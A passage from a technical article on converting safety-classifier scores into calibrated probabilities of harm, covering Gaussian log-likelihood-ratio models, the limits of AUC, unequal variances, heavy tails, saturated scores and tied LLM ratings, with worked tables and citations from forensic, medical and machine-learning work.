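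An operator with known benign items could use this average as a weak check on calibration. In the table, the 1% of benign items with high scores contribute 60% of the average. A sample of 50 benign items has about a 60% chance of containing none of them, in which case the average is near 0.4 even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated. *Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer et al., 2021) compared several calibration metrics on simulated Gaussian LLRs. *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics…* (Morrison, 2021) reports that the metrics based on these averages did not perform as desired in that comparison. Their dependence on a few rare items may be part of the reason.

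### Gaussian log-likelihood ratios

Now suppose that the LLRs of benign items follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (in this section $\sigma$ is always a standard deviation, not the logistic sigmoid):

$$f_B(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x-m)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Multiplying by $e^x$ gives the harmful density. The exponent becomes $x - (x-m)^2/2\sigma^2$, and completing the square turns it into

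$$-\frac{\left(x-(m+\sigma^2)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \left(m + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)$$

The left-hand term is the exponent of another Gaussian, with the same standard deviation and a mean of $m+\sigma^2$. The right-hand term does not involve $x$, so it only multiplies the density by a constant, $e^{m+\sigma^2/2}$. A density has to integrate to 1, so this constant must equal 1, which forces $m = -\sigma^2/2$. The harmful mean is then $-\sigma^2/2 + \sigma^2 = \sigma^2/2$. Writing $\mu$ for $\sigma^2/2$ gives

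$$x \mid B \sim \mathcal{N}(-\mu,\, 2\mu), \qquad x \mid H \sim \mathcal{N}(+\mu,\, 2\mu)$$

where the second entry in each bracket is the variance. If a calibrated LLR is Gaussian in one class, it is Gaussian in the other too, with the opposite mean and the same variance, and the variance is twice the harmful mean.

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the 1940s. Radar engineers used it in the 1950s, well before speaker recognition researchers did.

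Because the variance is tied to the mean, a better classifier has more widely spread LLRs, which can seem odd. Suppose a system gave harmful items LLRs around +4.5 and benign items LLRs around −4.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. At a stated LLR of 1, the ratio of the harmful density to the benign density would be $e^9$, but in a calibrated system it would be $e^1$. The stated LLRs would therefore be too small by a factor of nine. Multiplying them by nine would calibrate them, giving means of ±40.5 and a variance of 81, which is twice 40.5.

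Calibrated LLRs don't have to be Gaussian, so the Gaussian shape is an extra assumption. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer note that a pair of gamma distributions for the likelihood ratio also meets the calibration condition, though they found that these look nothing like real scores. Mixtures of several Gaussian pairs, each with its own $\mu$, meet it as well.

Noé and colleagues extend the result to more than two classes, such as benign requests, cyber misuse and biological misuse. The LLR becomes a vector with one fewer entry than there are classes. If this vector is Gaussian in one class, it is Gaussian in all of them with the same covariance matrix, and that matrix determines every mean. The model then has one free parameter for each pair of classes, so three classes need three parameters and five classes need ten. The paper is mainly conceptual, and its experiments use small synthetic datasets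 and handwritten digits.

### One number for discrimination

With two classes, the distribution of calibrated LLRs depends only on $\mu$. Two pieces of notation help relate $\mu$ to the figures that developers publish. The sensitivity index $d'$ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, is the distance between the two class means, measured in standard deviations. $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) that lies below $t$, so $\Phi(0)$ is 0.5 and $\Phi(2)$ is about 0.977. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$.

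The LLR means lie $2\mu$ apart, and $2\mu = \sigma^2$, so

$$d' = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma} = \sigma$$

The two distributions are mirror images about zero, so the miss rate and the false-positive rate are equal at a threshold of zero. The equal error rate is the share of harmful items below that threshold:

$$\text{EER} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

For the AUC, draw one harmful item and one benign item at random and subtract the benign LLR from the harmful one. The difference is Gaussian with mean $2\mu$ and variance $2\sigma^2$, and the AUC is the chance that it is positive:

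$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\mu}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) proves a more general version by the same subtraction and inverts it to simulate data with a chosen AUC. Solving the equal-variance relations for $d'$ gives $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$ and $d' = -2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{EER})$. A single operating point also determines $d'$, because $d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

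| $d'$ | Mean LLRs | AUC | Equal error rate | Likelihood ratio of the median harmful item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | 0.760 | 30.9% | 1.6 |
| 2 | ±2 | 0.921 | 15.9% | 7.4 |
| 3 | ±4.5 | 0.983 | 6.7% | 90 |
| 4 | ±8 | 0.998 | 2.3% | 2,981 |

In Hu's Safety-Flag test, for example, WildGuard missed 10.9% of harmful items and flagged 13.1% of benign ones. If its scores fitted the equal-variance Gaussian model, its $d'$ would be 2.35 and its AUC 0.95.

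When AUC is close to 1, a small change in it corresponds to a large change in the strength of evidence. The median harmful item has an LLR of $\mu$, which equals $[\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})]^2$. Its likelihood ratio is 68 at an AUC of 0.98 and 224 at an AUC of 0.99. An AUC given to two decimal places is therefore not precise enough for a good classifier, even if every assumption of the model holds exactly.

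### From raw scores to log-likelihood ratios

On the raw score scale, let harmful items have mean $m_1$, benign items mean $m_0$, and both classes variance $v$. The LLR is the logarithm of the ratio of the two Gaussian densities:

$$\text{LLR}(s) = \frac{(s-m_0)^2 - (s-m_1)^2}{2v}$$

Expanding the squares produces an $s^2$ in each, and these cancel because the two classes share one variance. What remains is a straight line:

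$$\text{LLR}(s) = as + b, \qquad a = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{v}, \qquad b = -a\,\frac{m_1 + m_0}{2}$$

The line crosses zero midway between the two means, where a score is equally likely in either class. It is steep when the means are far apart or the variance is small.

Morrison (2024), in *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios*, works an example with means of 3 and 6 and a variance of 1. The slope is (6 − 3)/1 = 3 and the intercept is −3 × 4.5 = −13.5, so

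$$\text{LLR}(s) = 3s - 13.5$$

The map moves the benign mean to −4.5 and the harmful mean to +4.5, and multiplies the standard deviation by 3. The variance becomes 9, which is twice 4.5, as calibration requires. Fitting the map again to these values gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so a second round of calibration changes nothing.

Suppose these were a safety classifier's scores and one in 1,000 items in its traffic were harmful. A score of 6, the average for harmful items, has an LLR of 4.5, which is a likelihood ratio of about 90. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are about 90 to 999 and the probability of harm is about 8%.

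| Score | LLR | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4.5 | 0.011 | 0.001% |
| 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 7 | 7.5 | 1,808 | 64% |
| 8 | 10.5 | 36,316 | 97% |

At this base rate, the probability that an item is harmful passes 50% at a score of 6.8. Only about a fifth of harmful items score that high, so most harmful items get a probability below 50%, even though the classifier's AUC is 0.983.

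An operator who knows only the AUC could not have built this table. The AUC gives $d'$, which is the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation $\sqrt{v}$. The slope $a$ equals $d'/\sqrt{v}$, so it also depends on how widely the scores spread on their own scale, and the intercept depends on where the midpoint lies. Here are three classifiers with a $d'$ of 3 and therefore the same AUC:

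| Benign mean | Harmful mean | Variance | Map | LLR at a score of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | $3s - 13.5$ | 4.5 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | $3s - 1.5$ | 16.5 |
| 30 | 60 | 100 | $0.3s - 13.5$ | −11.7 |

A score of 6 is strong evidence of harm if it comes from either of two of these classifiers, but strong evidence against harm if it comes from the third. The AUC determines the distribution that a calibrated classifier's LLRs would have, but converting a particular score to an LLR requires the two class means and their shared variance on the score axis.

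### Four assumptions

The straight-line map gives correct probabilities if four assumptions hold.

- *Harmful scores and benign scores are each Gaussian.* With rare harm, this has to be true far from the benign mean. In Morrison's example at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the score of 6.8 where harm becomes as likely as not lies 3.8 standard deviations above the benign mean. About one benign item in 14,000 scores higher, so a few hundred benign items can pin down the mean and variance but not the shape of the distribution out there.
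- *The two variances are equal.* Otherwise the $s^2$ terms do not cancel and the LLR follows a curve.
- *The LLR is a straight-line function of the score that the operator uses.* Gaussian shape and equal variances guarantee this, but only on the scale where they hold. If a guard's logit differences are Gaussian, its scores between 0 and 1 are not, although both versions have the same AUC. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026), on attacks that try to tell whether an example was in a model's training data, applies Gaussian models to logits for this reason: probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while logits can take any value. A straight line also means that an extra point of score counts the same everywhere. In Morrison's example it multiplies the odds of harm by 20, whether it takes the score from 2 to 3 or from 7 to 8.
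- *The two means and the variance are the same in deployment as in the data they came from.* The base rate can change freely, but a change in the kind of benign or harmful items can move any of the three numbers.

Errors in the means can change the probabilities a lot. A benchmark whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones, such as XSTest, would probably give too high a benign mean for ordinary traffic. If the true benign mean in the example were 2 instead of 3, the map would become $4s - 16$, and a score of 6 would mean a 75% probability of harm instead of 8%.

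Forensic scientists face the same problem in court. Morrison's 2021 paper describes a case in which the speakers had West Yorkshire accents and one set of recordings came from a covert device in a car, with engine and traffic noise. But the calibration data were high-quality recordings of people with standard southern English accents. Morrison points out that testing will not expose such a mistake if the practitioner chooses the test data by the same mistaken criteria as the calibration data.

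### The test on speaker recognition

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer used the model to calibrate scores. They take $m_1$ and $m_0$ from the average scores of labelled same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, set $v$ to a weighted average of the two classes' variances, and put these into the formulas for $a$ and $b$. The usual method in speaker recognition is logistic regression, which fits the line from labels as Platt scaling does. Morrison (2016), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, notes that when both classes are Gaussian with equal variance, logistic regression with equal weight on each class gives the same results as the Gaussian formulas.

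To compare the methods, they used the log-likelihood-ratio cost, $C_{llr}$:

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_H}\sum_{i \in H} \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{r_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{j \in B} \log_2\left(1+r_j\right)\right]$$

Here $N_H$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of items in each class. Confident mistakes increase the cost most. Giving a harmful item a likelihood ratio of 1/2 adds 1.6 to the sum for its class, and giving it 1/100 adds 6.7. A perfect system has a cost of 0, and one that always returns a likelihood ratio of 1 has a cost of 1. Values in between are hard to judge on their own. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) found published costs for speaker recognition ranging from 0.0002 to 0.98, depending partly on the dataset. It is more useful to compare the cost with its floor, the cost after isotonic regression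 fitted to the test labels. The floor shows how much of the cost comes from imperfect discrimination, which no increasing map could remove.

The test used telephone recordings from the 2008 and 2010 speaker-recognition evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer cut recordings to 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds or left them whole, then paired them in every combination of lengths, giving 25 lists of trials. The equal error rate ranged from 2.9% to 26% across the lists, equivalent under the model to AUCs between about 0.996 and 0.82. They fitted the maps on 427,375 trials from 2008 and tested them on about 10 million from 2010. The Gaussian recipe performed essentially as well as logistic regression, with an average loss of 0.375 compared with 0.376, and both were close to the floor of 0.370.

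They also tested whether the equal error rate alone can predict the quality of calibrated likelihood ratios. They used each list's equal error rate to compute the cost that a perfectly calibrated Gaussian system would have. It differed from the measured floor by 0.006 (root mean square), or about 2%, so the error rate did predict that quality for this system.

A second test used scores from a different recogniser, about 120 million for training and 80 million for evaluation. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer varied the weight given to each class when estimating the shared variance. At its best weight, the Gaussian method did about as well as logistic regression, and it was less sensitive to the choice of weight. They explain that the weight helps compensate for unequal variances by focusing the fit on a particular mix of the two classes.

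These are good results, but both tests used labelled scores to find the two means and the shared variance. They support the shape of the model in speaker recognition, but don't show how to find those three numbers without labels. Neither test involved a safety classifier. The scores also fit the model unusually well. On a plot of misses against false alarms with both axes stretched by $\Phi^{-1}$, equal-variance Gaussian scores form a straight line with a slope of −1. The average slope over the 25 lists was −0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer observe that their type of recogniser tends to produce more Gaussian scores than older types did.

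They measured that slope only for error rates between 0.1% and 50%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the false-positive rates that matter are below 0.01%, outside that range. They also argue that an equal-variance system is undesirable for applications that need very few false alarms.

When the scores are far from Gaussian, the recipe can do much worse than logistic regression. Morrison's 2016 paper simulated data with known true likelihood ratios and heavily skewed scores for different-source pairs. The median error was 0.281 for the equal-variance recipe and 0.124 for logistic regression, and Morrison recommends against the recipe. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer don't recommend it as a general technique either, because they expect it to fail on scores that don't resemble a Gaussian. Logistic regression does better because it fits the line directly to the labels, so an operator without labels cannot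 use it to guard against non-Gaussian scores. It remains common in forensic work, for instance in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026). Morrison's bi-Gaussianized method instead uses a nonlinear map from scores to LLRs, chosen so that the LLRs come close to the Gaussian pair.

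## Unequal variances, heavy tails and saturated scores

When harmful and benign scores have different variances, the squared terms in the two Gaussian densities don't cancel, so the LLR plotted against the score is a parabola instead of a straight line. A parabola changes direction, so over part of the score range a higher score means a lower probability of harm.

### Where the map turns round

Rescale the scores so that benign items have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let harmful items have mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The LLR is

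$$\text{LLR}(z) = \frac{z^2}{2} - \frac{(z-\Delta)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \ln\sigma$$

Its slope is $z - (z-\Delta)/\sigma^2$, which is zero at

$$z^* = -\frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2-1}$$

At a fixed base rate, the posterior probability rises and falls with the LLR, so both change direction at the same score. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derives the AUC of this model, which is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$ in the notation used here. The AUC is 0.95 for both classifiers below. The probabilities are calculated for a base rate of one harmful item in 1,000.

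| Score $z$ | Likelihood ratio, $\sigma=2$, $\Delta=3.68$ | Probability of harm | Likelihood ratio, $\sigma=0.5$, $\Delta=1.84$ | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 10.9 | 1.1% | near 0 | near 0 |
| −1.23 | 0.052 | 0.005% | near 0 | near 0 |
| 0 | 0.092 | 0.009% | 0.002 | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.26% | 14 | 1.4% |
| 2.45 | 8.3 | 0.83% | 19 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 42 | 4.1% | 12 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1,472 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.05% |
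| 5 | 108,000 | 99% | 0.001 | 0.0001% |

With $\sigma=2$, the probability of harm is lowest at a score of −1.23 and rises again below that. An item at −5 gets the same probability as one at 2.55, because the harmful distribution is wider than the benign one and eventually has the higher density on both sides. This matters little in practice, because the likelihood ratio exceeds 1 again only below −4.03, and about one benign item in 36,000 scores that low.

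With $\sigma=0.5$, the probability of harm peaks at a score of 2.45 and then falls, and 11% of harmful items score above the peak. A score above 3.86 counts as evidence that the item is benign. The likelihood ratio never exceeds 19, so no item gets a probability above 1.9%.

The ROC curve of an unequal-variance model has a matching defect, a "hook" where it dips below the diagonal that represents guessing. It crosses the diagonal at a false-positive rate of $\Phi(\Delta/(\sigma-1))$. This rate is 99.99% for $\sigma=2$, where nobody would set a threshold, but 0.012% for $\sigma=0.5$, which is about where an operator looking for very rare harm would want to set one.

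Scores for harmful items probably vary more than scores for benign ones, if other fields are a guide. Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022) note in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* that diseased patients typically have more variable test results than healthy ones. A binormal ROC curve becomes a straight line when both axes are transformed by $\Phi^{-1}$. Its slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here $1/\sigma$, a fact used in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026). *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) measured this slope for language models' confidence in their answers to trivia questions, with correct answers as the positive class. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, so confidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

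The trivia scores were not quite Gaussian, though. If they had been, the slope would have matched the directly fitted ratio of standard deviations, but for one Llama 3 model tuned to follow instructions, the slope was 0.63 and the ratio was 0.88. The paper describes the untuned version as closer to Gaussian, but that version's slope and ratio, 0.78 and 1.17, are further apart.

### Forcing the map to rise

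Medical statisticians generally treat the hook as a fault of the model. *Proper ROC models*, a textbook chapter on medical imaging, calls any fit that predicts worse-than-chance performance "scientifically indefensible". Hillis and colleagues also cite an observation by Pan and Metz that binormal curves fitted to reliable datasets don't have hooks.

Metz and Pan's "proper" binormal model removes the hook. It keeps the two Gaussians but uses them to describe a hidden variable, and it assumes that the observed score rises with the likelihood ratio of that variable. In the $\sigma=2$ example, hidden values of −5 and 2.55 have the same likelihood ratio, so they correspond to the same observed score. The AUC rises slightly, from 0.9501 to about 0.9506.

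The map now rises everywhere, but the likelihood ratio is still bounded. With $\sigma=0.5$, it approaches 19 at the highest scores instead of turning down. An operator who estimates $\sigma$ as slightly below 1 when it is slightly above 1 will cap the estimated probability of harm, even though the true probability has no such cap.

Isotonic regression does the same without Gaussians. As the threshold falls past a score, the ROC curve moves up by the share of harmful items with that score and right by the share of benign ones, so its slope there is the score's likelihood ratio. A map that never falls therefore needs a curve whose slope never increases from left to right. Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, prove that the algorithm behind isotonic regression gives the convex hull of the observed curve, which is the lowest such curve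 that lies on or above it. In the earlier example with six items, the hull cuts across the dent made by the two items in the wrong order, and its slope of 1 there gives both items a probability of 0.5, as before.

Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, compared the proper binormal map with Platt scaling and isotonic regression on simulated scores with an AUC of about 0.80. When both classes were Gaussian with equal variance, Platt scaling had the smallest error. When the scores followed beta distributions, which lie between 0 and 1, Platt scaling was biased. Its error was still smaller than the proper binormal map's with 30 or 50 labelled items per class, but larger with 200 or 300. Isotonic regression had the largest error throughout. On real scores from a lung-nodule detection system, with 360 nodules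 and 2,314 false detections, the 95% confidence intervals averaged 2.6 percentage points wide for Platt scaling, 2.8 for the proper binormal map and 5.5 for isotonic regression.

Chen and colleagues recommend the proper binormal map as a reasonable compromise for many applications. Fitting the map still requires labels, and a test at an AUC of 0.80 with equal numbers in each class puts little weight on the extreme scores that matter when harm is rare.

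### A binormal curve without Gaussian scores

The binormal model has a good reputation in medicine, but the studies behind it mostly test whether a binormal *curve* fits the ROC data. A good fit doesn't show that the scores themselves are Gaussian. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the curve unchanged, so scores that are far from Gaussian can still produce an exactly binormal curve.

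Hanley (1996), in *The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis*, took pairs of clearly non-Gaussian distributions, including exponential and beta pairs, and stretched the scale until the healthy group became Gaussian. Hanley judged by eye that the diseased group was then close to Gaussian too. This finding supports fitting binormal curves to ranks, as Metz's software does, because stretching the scale doesn't change the ranks.

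One of Hanley's pairs shows how applying the model to the scores themselves can go wrong. Suppose benign scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and harmful scores one with mean 4. The AUC is 0.8, and the true likelihood ratio at a score $x$ is $0.25\,e^{0.75x}$, which is 22.5 at a score of 6. Gaussians with the same means and variances give a likelihood ratio of about 59,000 at that score. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, the true probability of harm is 2.2%, but the Gaussian map gives 98%. Scores this high aren't rare among harmful items, 22% of which score above 6.

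The slope of a binormal curve at any point is a likelihood ratio. The curve therefore gives, for instance, the likelihood ratio at the score that 1% of benign items exceed, but it does not give the score itself. To find the score, the operator needs the transformation that makes the scores Gaussian. Hanley warns that nobody can estimate this transformation reliably from samples of the usual size, which in medicine seldom exceed a few hundred. It is also unclear whether the same transformation would suit future data.

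### The far end of the benign scores

Even on the right scale, the answer depends on a part of the benign distribution with hardly any data. Sameni shows that as the threshold rises, the precision of the flags approaches a value that depends only on the base rate and the likelihood ratio at the top of the scale.

This comparison reuses Morrison's example, shifted so that benign scores have mean 0 and harmful scores have mean 3, and changes only the tails. In one variation, one benign item in 1,000 is a look-alike, perhaps a security researcher's question, whose score comes from the harmful distribution. In the other, both classes keep the same centres and scale but follow Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails. The table gives the likelihood ratios and, in brackets, the probability of harm at a base rate of one in 1,000.

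| Score | Gaussian | Gaussian with look-alikes | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 (8.3%) | 83 (7.6%) | 19 (1.9%) |
| 4 | 1,808 (64%) | 644 (39%) | 32 (3.1%) |
| 5 | 36,316 (97%) | 973 (49%) | 25 (2.4%) |

The look-alikes lower the AUC by only about 0.0005, but they cap the likelihood ratio at 1,000, so no probability can exceed 50%. An operator could easily miss the look-alikes, since 37% of random samples of 1,000 benign items would contain none. With Student's t distributions, the likelihood ratio peaks at 32 and then falls back towards 1, because the two densities become nearly equal at extreme scores.

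Brümmer, Swart and van Leeuwen (2014), in *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition*, tested how much the choice of shape matters on real scores. They fitted maps on about 42 million labelled scores from one speaker recogniser, 0.07% of them from same-speaker pairs, and tested the maps on about 9 million newer scores. For a wide range of base rates, they turned each map's LLRs into decisions, counted the errors, and compared the result with that of the best threshold in hindsight.

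Straight-line maps worked well only near one base rate, which depended on the weight given to each class in the fit. A weight of 0.07% on same-speaker scores led to good decisions when matches were rare but poor decisions when matches were common, and a weight of 92% did the reverse. This held for both equal-variance Gaussians and logistic regression.

The non-linear maps stayed accurate over a wider range without that tuning, and differed from one another mainly at the lowest base rates. Isotonic regression did very well except at those rates. Brümmer and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since even 42 million scores may contain too few false alarms at the top of the scale to fit such a flexible map. Gaussians with separate variances did better than Student's t, which has an extra parameter for the weight of the tails. The team guesses that the real scores were skewed, which the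 symmetrical Student's t could imitate only by thickening both tails. The normal-inverse-Gaussian distribution, which has separate parameters for skew and tail weight, did best of the three, but the team hesitates to recommend it based on one dataset.

These results suggest that a curved map is worth trying when labels are plentiful, but they are less encouraging when there are none. Four reasonable shapes, fitted to more labelled data than any safety team is likely to have, still disagreed most at the low base rates where safety classifiers operate. A mild change in the scores between the two datasets may explain some of the disagreement, but safety traffic also changes.

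### Scores stuck at 0 and 1

Many safety scores don't have a tail to model, because they pile up at the ends of the scale. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a text-and-image guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict with one that writes only the label. The reasoning guard had 99.8% of its scores pinned at 0 or 1, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall. The label-only guard had an ECE of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning has probably determined the verdict in most cases before the guard writes it, so the probability of the verdict token reflects how clearly the reasoning ended more than how strong the case was.

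No increasing transformation can turn a spike of identical scores into a bell curve, because it moves them all to the same new value. The spike has a single likelihood ratio, as a flag without a score does, so every item in it gets the same probability of harm.

Some spikes come from rounding. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, any logit difference above about 17 becomes a probability of exactly 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the limit is about 6. Operators should log the logit difference if they can, since it may still rank items whose probabilities round to the same value. Checking whether that ranking is meaningful requires labels.

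Radiologists' ratings have a similar problem. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a study of scans for bowel disease, found that radiologists gave many patients extreme confidence scores. It argues that extreme scores are normal for a useful test, because the test's purpose is to identify or rule out disease. It also criticises most papers using the standard ROC software for not reporting how their scores are distributed.

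### Ratings with ties

Ratings that a language model writes out as numbers have ties at many points on the scale. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that each of about 40,000 emails was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 used 11 distinct values and GPT-4o used 10, while a small classifier trained for the task used 1,176.

They then chose thresholds on labelled validation emails, aiming to flag at most 1% of legitimate ones. With Claude's ratings, the threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate new emails, and neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression changed this. Both methods can change the probability attached to each of the 11 rating values, but neither can separate emails with the same rating, so in this test the threshold stayed between the same two values. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 0.8% but also cut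 recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. The emails between the two thresholds made up 6.3% of the phishing and 3.2% of the legitimate mail, a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with about 109 for emails above the stricter threshold.

Gaussian models can accommodate ties by treating each rating as an interval of a hidden continuous score, as radiology software does, but this requires estimating the interval boundaries. The alternative is to calculate each rating's probability directly. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) does this for credit ratings, using Bayes' rule with the share of each class at each rating in place of a density. This makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions, but 11 ratings require ten independent shares for each class, or 20 numbers in total, compared with three for the equal-variance Gaussian model.

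Averaging several runs can break some of the ties. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random, a single run produced 33 distinct values and the average of three runs produced 105. At a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, but each email required three calls to the model.

### Blatant and disguised harm

Harmful requests are also unlikely to form one bell curve. Some ask openly for a weapon or an exploit, while others come wrapped in a story or a code so that they score like ordinary traffic. The contaminated binormal model, which *Proper ROC models* describes for tumours that a radiologist may or may not be able to see, fits this situation well. A fraction $\alpha$ of harmful items is visible, with scores around $\mu$, and the rest score exactly like benign items. All the Gaussians have variance 1. The likelihood ratio is

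$$(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,e^{\mu z - \mu^2/2}$$

which always rises with the score. Suppose 80% of harmful items are visible and $\mu=3$. However low an item scores, its likelihood ratio never drops below 0.2, because a fifth of harmful items are spread among the benign ones. A very low score can therefore cut the odds of harm by a factor of five at most.

Fitting one Gaussian to all the harmful scores in this example gives a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.56. With this fit, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.087 at a score of −1.67, less than half the true value, and then wrongly rises as scores get lower. The relative error is smaller at the top of the scale. At a score of 5, the fit gives a likelihood ratio of 43,000, compared with a true value of 29,000. A mixture can therefore produce both the extra variance and the false reversal. Hanley suspected something similar in medicine,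 where several subtypes of a disease may explain why diseased patients' scores are more spread out.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* provides some evidence of such mixtures in language models. It groups inputs by the model's internal activity. One group held 60,372 unsafe inputs and 510 safe ones, and unsafe inputs concentrated in different groups from unfamiliar benign inputs. The pooled distribution of scores then depends on how much traffic each group contributes, and one new style of attack could change the distribution's shape.

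### Gaussian fits to safety classifiers

No published study appears to have fitted Gaussian distributions to both the harmful and the benign scores of a safety classifier and checked the resulting probabilities. In the closest work, *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three toxicity classifiers on top of language models and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the internal activations that harmful prompts produced. Each classifier's logit is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, and a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian values is Gaussian. If the harmful activations follow a mixture of Gaussians, the harmful logits should therefore do so too. The same argument would apply to a linear probe.

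Kezins and colleagues wanted to calculate how likely a harmful prompt is to score above the threshold, so they didn't need to model benign prompts. Their dataset had 10,000 harmful exchanges but only 100 benign ones, far too few to estimate the shape of the tail of the benign score distribution.

Published error rates allow a rough check on the variances. Under the binormal model, two operating points determine the slope of the stretched ROC curve. Claude's two thresholds in the phishing test give a slope of 0.59, so phishing ratings would have a standard deviation about 1.7 times that of legitimate ones. GPT-4o's thresholds give a slope of 1.14, so its phishing ratings would vary less than its legitimate ones, although one of its two points is based on about four false alarms. A line always fits two points perfectly, so neither slope is evidence that the ratings are Gaussian.

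## What AUC and single error rates leave undetermined

An operator without labels cannot measure the means and variances that the Gaussian maps need, but the classifier's developer has often published an AUC or an error rate. It is tempting to think that an AUC and a base rate together give the probability for a score. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The base rate and the likelihood ratio of the item's score determine the probability that the item is harmful.
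2. The score shows where the item ranks, for instance that it outscores 99.9% of benign items.
3. The AUC determines the likelihood ratio at each rank.

Premise 1 is Bayes' rule. The other two premises are false, even when the published AUC and the base rate are exactly right for the operator's traffic.

### The same AUC on any scale

You can't tell an item's rank from its raw score, even if you know the AUC, because the AUC is the same on every scale that keeps the items in order. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting proxy estimates, gives a short proof. Let $S_1$ and $S_0$ be the scores of a random harmful item and a random benign one. If $h$ is a strictly increasing function, then $h(S_1) > h(S_0)$ exactly when $S_1 > S_0$, so applying $h$ doesn't change the AUC. The whole ROC curve stays the same too, as *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) notes. The function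 has to be *strictly* increasing because otherwise it can give different scores the same value, as rounding can, and the AUC may then change.

Suppose a classifier computes a calibrated LLR, $x$, for each item. Its developer wants scores between 0 and 1 and can put $x$ through the logistic sigmoid directly, or divide or multiply it by four first. All three versions have the same AUC, but a score of 0.8 means something different in each:

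| Published score | $x$ at a score of 0.8 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid($x$) | 1.39 | 4 | 0.04% |
| sigmoid($x/4$) | 5.55 | 256 | 2.5% |
| sigmoid($4x$) | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.014% |

The temperatures in Hu's Safety-Flag test show that distortions of this size occur in practice. In principle they have no limit, because for any item, some increasing function gives it a score of 0.8. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) therefore describes the AUC as a measure of "potential" predictive ability.

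The same obstacle arises in going from probabilities to AUC. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, estimate the highest AUC any classifier could reach on a task. If they have the true probability for each item, they need no yes-or-no labels, because those probabilities determine the best possible AUC. If an unknown increasing function has distorted the probabilities, they use labels and isotonic regression to undo the distortion.

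### Three classifiers with an AUC of 0.95

Even if the operator knows an item's rank, the likelihood ratio at that rank depends on the shape of the ROC curve, which the AUC doesn't determine.

Take three classifiers whose benign scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their harmful scores are Gaussian with standard deviations $\sigma$ of 0.5, 1 and 2. Under this model the AUC is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$, where $\Delta$ is the harmful mean. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645, all three have an AUC of 0.95 if

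$$\Delta = 1.645\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$$

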